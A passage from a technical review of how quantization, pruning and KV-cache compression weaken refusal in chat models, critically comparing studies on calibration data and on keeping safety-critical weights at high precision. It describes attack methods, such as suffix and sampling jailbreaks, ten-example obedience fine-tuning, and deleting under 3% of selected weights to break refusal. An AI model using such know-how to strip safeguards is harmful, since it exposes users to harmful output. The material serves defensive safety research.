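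High coverage does not guarantee protection, because the inequality gives only a lower bound on the variance. A behavior that depends equally on both weights has a coverage of 2.125, which seems high, and the bound guarantees only that the variance is at least 0.94θ. The actual variance is 4.25θ, because one poorly covered weight is enough to make the margin unreliable.

The proposition doesn't directly apply to refusal in ordinary 4-bit models. Standard AWQ and GPTQ copies give nearly every weight the same number of bits, which isn't the allocation the proof assumes. Mixed formats come closer. In a nominally 2-bit build that Ferrara measured, the attention weights averaged 3.55 bits and the neuron layers 2.14. The proof also assumes that weights contribute separately, which discards the off-diagonal entries of H. Those entries produced the entire effect in the GPTQ example above.

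More importantly, Ferrara did not measure coverage. Ferrara's evidence for low coverage of bias-related behavior is that such behavior got worse under compression while general ability held up, but that is the result the proposition was meant to explain. The worsening is also uncertain. An independent judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of a Qwen model's open-ended answers at about 5 bits per weight and in 26.7% at about 3 bits, and Ferrara treats the rise as provisional.

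Ferrara argues that refusal of overtly harmful requests should have fairly high coverage, because training reinforces it heavily and chat-style calibration texts exercise it somewhat. The measurements support this, at least for that model, which refused 97.9% of direct harmful requests at full precision, 97.8% at 5.2 bits and 98.4% at 2.8 bits.

Most of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies lost refusals, which suggests the opposite, though for much smaller models. Kadadekar also found that the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons. Low coverage would produce this excess, but it appeared in copies that kept their refusals as well as in those that lost them, and Kadadekar did not vary the calibration texts. Coverage remains a plausible reason to add safety examples, but measuring how much it explains would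 require computing C for refusal.

### Requests, refusals and harmful answers

"Safety calibration" can mean calibrating on at least three kinds of text: harmful requests alone, harmful requests followed by refusals, or harmful requests followed by harmful answers. The effect of each depends on whether the compression method only collects statistics from the text or trains on it. GPTQ, AWQ, Wanda and SparseGPT collect statistics. QLoRA and other methods that fine-tune on example text change the weights to make that text more likely.

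| Calibration text | Method that collects statistics | Method that trains on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | Helps keep the original's computation up to the first word of its reply | Learns the wording of requests, which has little bearing on replies |
| Request and refusal | Also helps keep the computation that produces the refusal | Learns to refuse |
| Request and harmful answer | Helps keep the computation on harmful text, whether or not the original would have written it | Learns to comply |

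The table's entries are inferred from how the methods work, and most have not been tested in experiments. They suggest that a harmful answer is much less dangerous in GPTQ's data than in QLoRA's, because GPTQ tries to reproduce the original model's layer outputs on that text, and those outputs still make a refusal more likely at the point where the reply begins.

The formatting of calibration data probably matters too. Chat models receive requests wrapped in special markers, and the decision to refuse occurs just after the marker that opens the reply. Web pages don't contain these markers, so calibrating on them doesn't cover that position. Neither does calibrating on harmful requests without the markers.

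### Ten training examples

In the best-known comparison of quantization data with different safety content, Chen and colleagues used three sets of ten examples each. The benign set came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The harmful set paired requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, with harmful answers. The third set, which they call indirectly harmful, paired harmless instructions with replies written to make the model more obedient.

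They tested three methods that train on the examples: AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA. AQLM stores groups of weights as sums of entries from learned tables and then fine-tunes the result. LLM-QAT is a form of quantization-aware training that trains all the weights. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at 4 bits on plain AdvBench requests.

| Model and method | Benign set (%) | Obedience set (%) | Harmful set (%) |
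|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct, AQLM | 25.3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLM-QAT | 20.7 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct, QLoRA | 39.4 | 68.6 | 61.3 |

At full precision, the ASR was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table. For example, the text gives 73.5% for AQLM with the obedience set on Llama and 83.7% for LLM-QAT with the harmful set. The pattern is the same with either set of figures.

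These results are mainly evidence that training on bad data harms a model. If rounding were responsible, a finer grid should help a lot, but with AQLM at 8 bits, Llama's three rates were 17.1%, 73.3% and 75.3%, only about 2 points below the 4-bit rates. Chen and colleagues modelled the sets on earlier work that had weakened refusal by fine-tuning full-precision models. The comparison lacks a control, a full-precision Llama trained on the same ten examples, so we can't tell how much of the 77.4% is due to quantization.

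The 18.5% in the benign column is harder to interpret, because the ten harmless conversations and the rounding could each have contributed to it. AQLM's compression alone need not reduce safety that much. When Kharinaev and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 2 bits with AQLM, a model judge rated 89.0% of its replies to provocative questions safe, compared with 93.1% at full precision. The models and the prompts differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

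The obedience set did more damage than the openly harmful set in four of the six rows, so screening the training data for harmful content would not have caught the worst set.

The experiment can't show whether safety examples help, because none of the three calibration sets contains a refusal. It also leaves out AWQ, which Chen and colleagues list as needing no dataset, although AWQ needs calibration texts to set its scales. They conclude that AQLM with benign data is safer than AWQ, but the results aren't comparable because they tested the AWQ model with the decoding attack and the other models with plain requests.

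### Pruning with refusals as the calibration text

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Chhabra and Khalili used Wanda to prune half the weights from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, varying only the calibration set. To build one set, they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 420 harmful requests from AdvBench and kept the ones it refused, along with its replies. The other set was Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, with the safety-related prompts removed.

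They then tested each model on 100 other AdvBench requests. In the sampling attack the tester draws five replies per request under altered settings, and in the suffix attack the tester appends a string of characters optimized to defeat refusal. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Test | Llama-2 unpruned | Llama-2, Alpaca | Llama-2, refusals | Llama-3 unpruned | Llama-3, Alpaca | Llama-3, refusals |
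|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no chat markers | 16 | 17 | 17 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sampling attack, chat markers | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| Sampling attack, no chat markers | 27 | 31.6 | 26 | 4.6 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Suffix attack | 9 | 24 | 13 | 1 | 13 | 4 |

Calibration sets with refusals gave a lower ASR than Alpaca in seven of the eight comparisons and the same ASR in the eighth. If the model calibrated on Alpaca counts as damaged and the one calibrated with refusals as repaired, the recovered share under the suffix attack is 0.73 for Llama-2 and 0.75 for Llama-3. That is a good result for changing an input file. Magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration set, raised Llama-2's ASR to 60% on plain requests and 35% under the suffix attack.

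The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With 100 requests per model, the margin of error is about 11 points for Llama-2's 11-point gap under the suffix attack and about 8 points for Llama-3's 9-point gap. Chhabra and Khalili identified refusals by searching the replies for refusal phrases. They took the calibration and test requests from the same list, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of harm. They also checked general ability on five standard tasks, such as HellaSwag, but none of these would show whether a model refuses harmless requests.

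The comparison also can't separate the effect of harmful requests from the effect of refusals, because one set had both and the other had neither. Harmful requests alone might have worked as well. The Alpaca set excluded safety prompts by design, so it may be a weaker baseline than a general chat collection.

Nor did the refusal text keep the model's internals as they were. In the pruned Llama-2, the refusal direction was strongest at a different layer and token position than in the original, even when the calibration set consisted of refusals. (Chhabra and Khalili's own repair, AIRD, works on that direction and belongs with the other methods for pruned models.)

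A comparable test for quantization appears to be missing. No study discussed so far has run GPTQ or AWQ twice on the same model, once with ordinary text and once with refusals mixed in, and compared the ASR. Chhabra and Khalili calibrated AWQ only on the Pile, a general collection of text. Q-realign uses 150 harmful and 50 benign samples, but it also adds a safety objective to the quantization, so it doesn't test the effect of the data alone.

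Kaya's results give some reason to run the experiment. The AWQ and GPTQ copies in that study had the same file format and size as the default 4-bit copy, which uses no calibration data. GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.2 points, about half as much as default rounding did, while AWQ barely changed it (+1.0). For Qwen2.5-3B after a forced start, AWQ raised the rate of harmful replies by 4.8 points, nearly as much as the default. So choosing the rounded values differently can change refusal at a fixed number of bits. These results don't show whether changing only the calibration texts can do the same, because the copies differ in algorithm as well as in data.

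### How many examples, and which

The usual calibration set for pruning, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also uses, is 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens (262,144 in total) from C4, a large collection of web pages. GPTQ's matrix H and Wanda's input sizes are both sums over tokens, and neither makes safety tokens count more heavily than others. If 100 harmful requests of 20 tokens each are added, they make up less than 1% of the total. The tokens at which the model decides whether to refuse, one per request, make up 0.04%. Adding a few refusals to a standard set may therefore change almost nothing unless they produce unusually large inputs to the weights that matter. Replacing a sizeable share of the web text, or making the safety tokens count more heavily, would have more effect, at some risk to general ability.

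If the calibration set has fewer tokens than a layer has inputs, some combinations of weight errors don't change the layer's outputs on that set, so GPTQ gets no information about them. A typical layer in a 7-billion-weight model has 4,096 inputs, and ten short examples would contain far fewer tokens than that.

The only measurements of set size for a safety purpose come from models that read images as well as text. Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, changed Wanda's score so that it depends on how much an input grows when a safety prompt precedes the request:

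score = |W| × √max(‖A_safe‖² − ‖A_plain‖², 0)

A_safe and A_plain are the activations with and without the safety prompt. Weights whose inputs don't change when the prompt is added get a score of zero, and the method deletes them first. The calibration data were images of subjects such as guns and blood, each paired with a request to describe the scene.

Li and colleagues varied the set from 2 to 512 samples on Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct and measured the share of harmful queries that got a safe reply. Safety rose with the size of the set, peaked near 64 samples and then slowly declined. They suggest that larger sets bring in activations unrelated to safety. That may be right, but the peak could also be partly chance, because when they repeated the pruning six times with 128 samples, the results varied modestly at 20% sparsity and much more at 50%.

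The composition of the calibration set also mattered. Calibrating on samples from the same safety benchmark used for testing gave high scores on that benchmark, but the scores varied more with sparsity and the choice of samples than they did with the more varied image set. This is a reason to be cautious about the AdvBench result above, where the calibration and test requests came from the same source.

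A higher safety score can also come from a less capable model. When a general prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") replaced the safety prompt, the LLaVA model pruned to 50% gave safe replies to all the queries in one benchmark, up from 89.2%, but its accuracy at reading text in images fell from 57.5% to 47.5%. Li and colleagues attribute the extra safety to lost ability.

The method also worked on one of two text-only models. At 50% sparsity and with no safety prompt at test time, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave safe replies to 91.6% of jailbreak prompts, up from 69.6% before pruning, while ordinary Wanda reached 75.2%. Vicuna-7B went from only 5.4% to 6.3%; it had very little refusal behavior for the calibration data to identify.

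## Keeping safety-critical weights at high precision

Better calibration texts change how a method rounds the weights, but the method still rounds nearly all of them to the coarse grid. An engineer can instead score each weight for its importance to refusal, keep the highest-scoring ones at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. Researchers call the weights they keep at 16 bits safety-critical, though their scoring rules differ. The approach needs a set of scoring texts but no training, and it makes the model file larger.

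### Scoring weights with gradients

SNIP, a score from the pruning literature, estimates how much the model's loss on a text would change if a weight became zero. The loss is −log p(answer | request), which is low when the model finds the answer likely. If g is the gradient of that loss with respect to a weight w, a small move in the weight changes the loss by about g times the move. Setting the weight to zero moves it by −w, so the score is

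SNIP(w) = |w × g|, averaged over the examples

The absolute value comes before the average, so a gradient of +0.5 on one example and −0.5 on another do not cancel.

The table applies this to the four weights from the first section, with invented gradients. The last column is the effect of 4-bit rounding on the safety loss, estimated as the rounding error times the safety gradient.

| Weight | Gradient, safety text | Gradient, general text | SNIP, safety | SNIP, general | Effect of rounding |
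|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| −0.40 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.001 |

If the engineer can protect two weights, SNIP selects −0.40 and 0.35, the two that rounding affects least. SNIP measures the damage from deleting a weight, which grows with the weight's size. But when weights are rounded to a shared grid, a small weight can have as large a rounding error as a big one.

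One good reason to protect large weights anyway is that storing an outlier separately and recomputing the scale makes the neighbouring weights more accurate. Neither of the two papers that protect safety-critical weights reports whether the scale was recomputed.

### Weights that refusal shares with everything else

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used such scores to find out how few weights one would have to delete to break refusal. They collected Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals to 420 AdvBench requests and used them as the answers in the loss, as Chhabra and Khalili did later. They prepared a long version with the whole reply and a short one with only the words that announce the refusal, such as "I am sorry".

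Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores destroyed refusal, along with almost all of the model's other abilities. Its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two options per question and three offer four.

To separate the two, they ranked the weights again on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, with safety-related examples filtered out. They then selected the weights in the top q% for safety that were not also in the top p% for general ability. In the table above, the top two weights for safety are −0.40 and 0.35. The top one for general ability is −0.40, so only 0.35 remains.

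Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights, chosen this way, raised the attack success rate (ASR) to close to 100% on plain requests, under a suffix attack and under a sampling attack. Accuracy stayed above 0.5, but a fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. The top safety weights and the top general weights overlapped less in the neuron layers than in the attention layers.

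Wei and colleagues also tried scores that use activations but not gradients. One was the Wanda score, which multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input, counting only inputs that occur while the model writes its answer. It performed slightly worse than SNIP in early tests, so they used SNIP for the set difference. They also trained a classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The classifiers for more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But at the same level of general ability, deleting the most accurate heads damaged refusal less than deleting the weights found by the set difference, so a part of the model can carry information about harm without being what makes the model refuse.

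### Squared gradients and Critical Weight Protection

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, replace SNIP with the squared gradient and subtract general importance instead of removing overlapping weights:

safety score = average of g² on AdvBench − β × average of g² on general text

The general text is Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. β sets how much a weight's general importance lowers its score. With β = 1, the four weights above score 0.24, −0.27, 0.60 and 0.03. The method would protect the weights 0.07 and 0.12, which rounding affects most.

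Squared gradients are better than SNIP scores for choosing which weights to protect from rounding. If rounding gives every weight in a group a random error of about the same size, the typical change in the loss from one weight's error is proportional to its gradient magnitude |g|, regardless of the weight's size. The average squared gradient also approximates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to each weight.

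Al Hakim and colleagues also want to preserve fairness, so they compute a second score. Its loss is the gap between the model's losses on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped endings of a sentence, and it uses Wikipedia as its general text. They add the two scores and keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits, so the 60% covers both safety and fairness. They describe no rescaling, so whichever loss produces larger gradients will dominate the ranking.

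Each of the four datasets contributes 128 examples. The computation takes only a few hundred forward and backward passes through the full-precision model, but it also needs memory to accumulate a score for every weight.

### Which answers the safety gradient uses

The gradient for a harmful request depends on which answer the loss is computed on. Wei and colleagues used refusals. AdvBench pairs each instruction with a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is", and contains no refusals. Al Hakim and colleagues describe their safety loss only as the cross-entropy loss on AdvBench and don't mention generating refusals, so they probably used the compliant openings.

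That would be disastrous in training, but a score does not change any weights, and squaring removes the sign of the gradient. Suppose the model has only two possible openings, a refusal with probability p and a compliant one with probability 1 − p, and let s be the effect of a given weight on the gap between their scores. The squared gradient is then

(1 − p)² × s² if the answer is a refusal

p² × s² if the answer is compliant

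For a single request, both answers rank the weights identically. They differ in how much each request counts when the scores are averaged.

| Request | Factor with a refusal | Factor with a compliant opening |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline (p = 0.55) | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| Confidently refused (p = 0.99) | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

The borderline request counts about 2,000 times as much as the confident one with refusals, but about a third as much with compliant openings. Rounding flips the model's responses to borderline requests, so refusals should be the better choice.

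Refusals cause a different problem when the method subtracts general importance. A safety-trained model predicts its own refusals almost perfectly, so their gradients are tiny. The general term would then dominate, and the method would protect the weights that matter least to ordinary text. With compliant openings, the safety term is large and the subtraction may hardly matter. Al Hakim and colleagues found that changing β from 0.5 to 1.5 moved Llama's ASR by no more than 1 point, and concluded that β needs little tuning. Either imbalance would produce the same result, because when one term dominates the score, the ranking is nearly the same for every β. Publishing the sizes of the two terms would show whether one dominates, and which.

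### Results on three models

Al Hakim and colleagues applied the method to AWQ copies of Gemma-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with β = 1 and 60% of the weights protected. They used AdvBench for scoring and other prompt collections for testing, which is fairer than testing on AdvBench again.

Do-Not-Answer contains 939 requests that a model should refuse. HEx-PHI contains 300 harmful instructions, each tested with the 49-reply decoding attack. MultiJail contains 315 unsafe prompts per language, and a model judge labels each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant). The table gives the ASR for Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI and the share of safe replies for MultiJail, all in percent. The 8-bit rows are from LLM.int8(), a standard 8-bit method tested in the same study.

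| Copy | Bits per weight | Do-Not-Answer ASR | HEx-PHI ASR | English safe | Korean safe | Arabic safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, full precision | 16 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 8 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 93.1 | 49.8 | 58.8 |
| Gemma, AWQ | 4 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Gemma, protected | 11.2 | 6.6 | 9.3 | 92.5 | 54.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama, full precision | 16 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
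| Llama, 8-bit | 8 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 83.1 | 13.3 | 28.3 |
| Llama, AWQ | 4 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Llama, protected | 11.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen, full precision | 16 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen, 8-bit | 8 | 3.3 | 12.7 | 88.1 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen, AWQ | 4 | 3.6 | 14.0 | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen, protected | 11.2 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

AWQ did little damage in English, so there was little to repair. The clearest loss was Gemma's on Do-Not-Answer, where the ASR rose from 5.4% to 8.0%. Protection brought it down to 6.6%, a recovered share of 0.56. That improvement of 1.4 points is about 13 of the 939 requests, and its margin of error is around 2 points.

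The large gains are in Korean and Arabic, but they are hard to interpret as repairs because the protected model was much safer than the full-precision one. Protection raised Llama's share of safe responses from 9.6% to 66.1% in Korean, compared with 15.2% at full precision, and from 24.7% to 89.1% in Arabic, compared with 31.9% at full precision.

Most of Llama's replies that weren't judged safe were invalid rather than harmful. At full precision, the judge marked 58.1% of its Korean replies and 46.0% of its Arabic ones as invalid. The AWQ copy was less coherent but gave fewer harmful answers. With AWQ, the share of invalid replies rose to 67.6% in Korean and 63.8% in Arabic, while the share of unsafe replies fell from 26.3% to 22.4% in Korean and from 21.4% to 11.1% in Arabic.

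Al Hakim and colleagues do not publish this breakdown for the protected copy. However, 66.1% of its Korean replies were safe, so at most 33.9% were invalid, at least 24 points fewer than for the original. A copy that keeps 60% of the original's weights and approximates the rest should not write much better Korean than the original. A difference between the runs, such as the prompt format, would explain the jump more easily than the protected weights do. The protected Llama and Qwen copies also have the same Arabic rate, 842 of 945 replies, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

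The method also improved slightly on GPTQ. Qwen's ASR on HEx-PHI was 12.7% (38 of 300 instructions) at full precision, 15.0% (45) with GPTQ and 13.7% (41) with protection.

Nobody tested these copies on harmless requests that look harmful. Al Hakim and colleagues ran AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's replies to general instructions with a reference model's. The protected copies won about as often as the AWQ copies or slightly more often, except for Qwen, whose win rate fell from 76.5% to 75.0%. This test would not detect a rise in over-refusal.

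### SNIP against squared gradients

Al Hakim and colleagues also protected Llama's weights with SNIP, using Chen and colleagues' formula, and varied the share of weights they protected. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Protected share | Do-Not-Answer, squared gradient | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP | HEx-PHI, squared gradient | HEx-PHI, SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
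| 40% | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

For comparison, the full-precision model scored 6.1% on Do-Not-Answer and 9.7% on HEx-PHI, and plain AWQ scored 6.0% and 9.0%.

The paper concludes that its score, the squared gradient, outperforms SNIP, especially on fairness, but the safety results are split. SNIP had the lower attack success rate (ASR) in all three Do-Not-Answer comparisons, and the squared gradient had the lower ASR in all three on HEx-PHI. The largest HEx-PHI gap, in the 20% comparison, is 8 of 300 instructions.

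Protecting fewer weights did not consistently weaken refusal either. With the squared gradient, the HEx-PHI rate fell as the protected share went from 60% to 20%. But Llama's AWQ copy had lost no refusals on these two tests, so the comparison can't show whether 20%, or any other share, would be enough for a damaged model. Gemma would have been more informative, but Al Hakim and colleagues tested it only at 60%.

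### Q-resafe without the training

Chen and colleagues are better known for their trained safety patch, but they also tested a version with no training. They computed SNIP scores on the full-precision model, kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and quantized the rest to 4, and then ran the decoding attack on the result. On Llama-2-7B-Chat this recovered nearly all the loss, with shares of 0.89 to 1.02 as calculated earlier. On Gemma-7B-Instruct the recovered shares were slightly lower:

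| Sampling setting | Full precision (ASR, %) | 4-bit AWQ (ASR, %) | Protected (ASR, %) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 9.4 | 15.2 | 9.8 | 0.93 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 | 0.95 |
| Top-k 500 | 9.6 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 0.88 |
| Top-k 200 | 9.6 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 0.88 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 10.1 | 16.6 | 10.9 | 0.88 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 10.4 | 17.9 | 11.1 | 0.91 |

General quality barely changed. On MT-Bench, where a judge marks conversations out of 10, Gemma scored 6.25 at full precision, 6.14 with AWQ and 6.19 with protection.

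These are the best results for protection without training, because AWQ had clearly reduced refusals and protection restored them in every setting. They are harder to explain, though, because Chen and colleagues' score doesn't subtract a weight's general importance. The paper also reports using Alpaca-cleaned, a collection of mostly everyday instructions, to find safety-critical weights in a related experiment. If Chen and colleagues used similar data here, the selected weights may be important in general, not specifically for safety.

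The 8-bit results are another difficulty. If rounding had caused the loss of safety, a grid eighteen times finer should have removed most of it. Yet at temperature 0.95, Gemma's ASR was 15.1% at 8 bits and 15.2% at 4 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues measured a similar pattern for Gemma on Do-Not-Answer, with 7.7% at 8 bits and 8.0% at 4. Something other than the size of the weight errors may have raised the ASR, such as a difference in how the quantized copies ran. In that case, it is unclear why keeping some weights at 16 bits would help.

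### What protection costs in memory

Chen and colleagues label their protected copy "4-bit", but its average depends on the protected share. If a fraction k of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest go to 4, the average is

16k + 4(1 − k) = 4 + 12k bits per weight

That gives an average of 11.2 bits when 60% of the weights are protected, 8.8 at 40% and 6.4 at 20%. Chen and colleagues protect 60% unless they state otherwise, so their "4-bit" copy would average 11.2 bits and their "8-bit" copy 12.8.

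The file also has to record which weights are protected, most simply with a map that uses one bit per weight. The table gives the sizes for a model with 7 billion weights, leaving out the scales, which add slightly to every quantized file.

| Copy | Average bits | With map | Size with map (GB) | With map, protected weights at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, nothing protected | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
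| 20% protected | 6.4 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 40% protected | 8.8 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 60% protected | 11.2 | 12.2 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| Plain 8-bit | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | – |
| Full precision | 16.0 | 16.0 | 14.0 | – |

A protected copy is larger than a plain 8-bit copy once more than a third of its weights are kept at 16 bits, or more than a quarter if the map is counted. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the map counted, the protected copy is only 24% smaller than the original file, while an 8-bit copy is 50% smaller.

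Neither group compares copies of equal size. Al Hakim and colleagues compare their protected copies mainly with 4-bit AWQ copies, which are about a third of the size, although they had 8-bit results for the same models. Compared with the 8-bit copies, the protected Gemma copy's ASR on Do-Not-Answer was 1.1 points lower, a difference of about 10 requests, and the protected Qwen copy's was identical. Chen and colleagues include 8-bit AWQ in their table, and their protected copy clearly beats it but is at least 40% larger. They give file sizes only for the trained patch, whose 4-bit Llama copy takes 3.5 GB.

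Storing the protected weights at 8 bits would be an obvious way to save space. Their rounding errors would be about eighteen times smaller than at 4 bits, and the 60% copy would shrink to 7.4 bits per weight, but neither group tried it. *WINDQuant* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), which is aimed at general ability, stores a small share of important weights at 8 bits and most of the rest at around 2. Its reported averages include the protected weights, so a copy listed at 2 bits per weight is close to that size, apart from the record of positions, which the formula omits.

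### What protection does to speed

Neither group reports the speed of a protected copy. Researchers can test refusal without a working mixed-precision format by storing the rounded values in an ordinary 16-bit file. The resulting model gives the same answers as the mixed-precision copy would, but it takes as much memory as the original and runs no faster. Kaya built the comparison copies described earlier this way.

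The speed of a real mixed format would be limited by how fast the processor can fetch the weights. On a laptop that reads 100 GB per second from memory, a 7-billion-weight model could generate about 7 tokens per second at 16 bits, 9 with 60% of the weights protected, 14 at 8 bits and 29 at 4. These are upper limits because they ignore all other work.

Scattered positions also add work. A graphics processor is fast because it applies the same operation to long blocks of numbers. When protected weights are in arbitrary places, the program must check the map for each weight and count the protected weights before it to find the right 16-bit value. Alternatively, the program can store a complete 4-bit matrix and a separate list of the 16-bit weights, compute with each, and add the results. If each list entry includes a 16-bit column number, a protected weight takes 32 bits in the list on top of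 its 4-bit slot in the matrix. At 60% protected, the total would be 4 + 0.6 × 32 = 23.2 bits per weight, more than the original model. At 3% it would be about 5 bits, so this layout suits methods that protect very few weights. Protecting whole channels or layers avoids the extra work of scattered positions because the program needs only one setting for each channel or layer.

### Does refusal depend on a few weights?

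Keeping 3% of the weights at 16 bits would add only 0.36 bits per weight to a 4-bit model, plus storage for their positions, but it may not preserve refusal. Wei and colleagues showed that deleting fewer than 3% of the weights breaks refusal, which doesn't imply that preserving those weights keeps it. They also froze the top-ranked safety weights and fine-tuned the others. After training on 10 examples from Alpaca, the attack success rate on plain requests was 53% with nothing frozen and 23% with two thirds of the weights frozen. With 100 examples, the rates were 94% and 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Rounding disturbs the model less than training does because its errors don't push the model in a chosen direction, but it also changes the unprotected weights.

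The flip formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of how concentrated refusal would have to be. The estimate is for a request whose refusal margin is twice the typical shift in an unprotected 4-bit copy, assuming that each weight's rounding error contributes independently to the shift.

| Protected weights | Chance that the refusal flips |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| 3%, each contributing 10 times the variance of an ordinary weight | 1.1% |
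| 3%, each contributing 100 times the variance | 0.003% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 1.3% |
| 60%, chosen at random | 0.08% |
| None, but all weights at 8 bits | Practically zero |

Keeping a few weights at high precision works only if they are far more influential than the others. Protecting a random 60% of the weights also works, since it removes 60% of the variance from quantization. So a low attack success rate (ASR) at 60% is no evidence that the score used to choose the weights identifies the ones responsible for refusal.

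Neither group compared its safety results with a control copy, or ideally several, in which the same share of weights was protected at random. The closest test was for fairness. Al Hakim and colleagues reversed their score for Gemma, protecting the 60% of weights most important to general text and least important to fairness. This model did slightly worse than plain AWQ on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations (64.9 against 66.0, where higher is better). It is odd that protecting 60% of the weights should make a model worse than protecting none, but the test has about 2,100 items, so the 1.1-point gap may be noise.

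## Protecting sensitive layers and the key-value cache

Protecting whole layers or channels avoids the bookkeeping needed to protect scattered weights. Because a model has only a few dozen layers, an engineer can also test them directly by compressing them one at a time and counting how many refusals disappear.

General methods for assigning bits by layer don't usually measure refusals. *FAMPWQ* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rounds one weight matrix at a time and measures how much the average squared gradients change, then uses reinforcement learning to search for the best allocation of bits within a storage budget. Llama 3 8B has 224 such matrices, so three possible precisions give about 10¹⁰⁶ allocations. The paper's main results are perplexity, accuracy and win rates in comparisons scored by a model judge. Rakka and colleagues likewise compare mixed-precision methods on perplexity and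 general tasks. These results don't show whether a layer that tolerates 3 bits on ordinary text also tolerates 3 bits on a harmful request. Measuring each matrix's sensitivity on refusals would be a small change to FAMPWQ.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* does choose layers by counting lost refusals, but it protects the model's working memory, not its weights.

### The key-value cache

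Each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. To generate the next token, the layer multiplies a query vector by each earlier key to get a score, then mixes the earlier values in proportions set by the scores. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the program stores them in the key-value (KV) cache.

The cache grows with the conversation. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and its keys and values contain 4,096 numbers each, so at 16 bits every token adds 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.5 MB. After some 27,000 tokens the cache would be larger than the 14 GB of weights. (Many newer models share keys and values between attention heads, which shrinks the cache.)

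The cache is empty until a conversation begins, so the program has to quantize each entry as it writes it. Operators set the cache's precision separately from that of the weights, so a service can run the developer's original 16-bit weights and still refuse fewer harmful requests. In the KV-cache study, Qwen-2.5-7B ran on vLLM, a program for running models on servers, and received 100 AdvBench requests. The model refused 99 with a 16-bit cache, 93 with one 8-bit floating-point format and 69 with a coarser one.

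### Refusals lost and gained

The study covers eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, and it kept the weights at 16 bits while reducing the cache to as few as 2. The WildGuard classifier labelled the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200. The main measure is the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance. The table shows six cases on the 520 AdvBench requests.

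| Model and cache bits | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache (%) | Refusal rate, quantized cache (%) | Original refusals lost (%) | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 | 63.1 | 61.9 | 15.2 | 5.2, 5.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 | 91.9 | 74.6 | 20.1 | 5.3, 6.7 |
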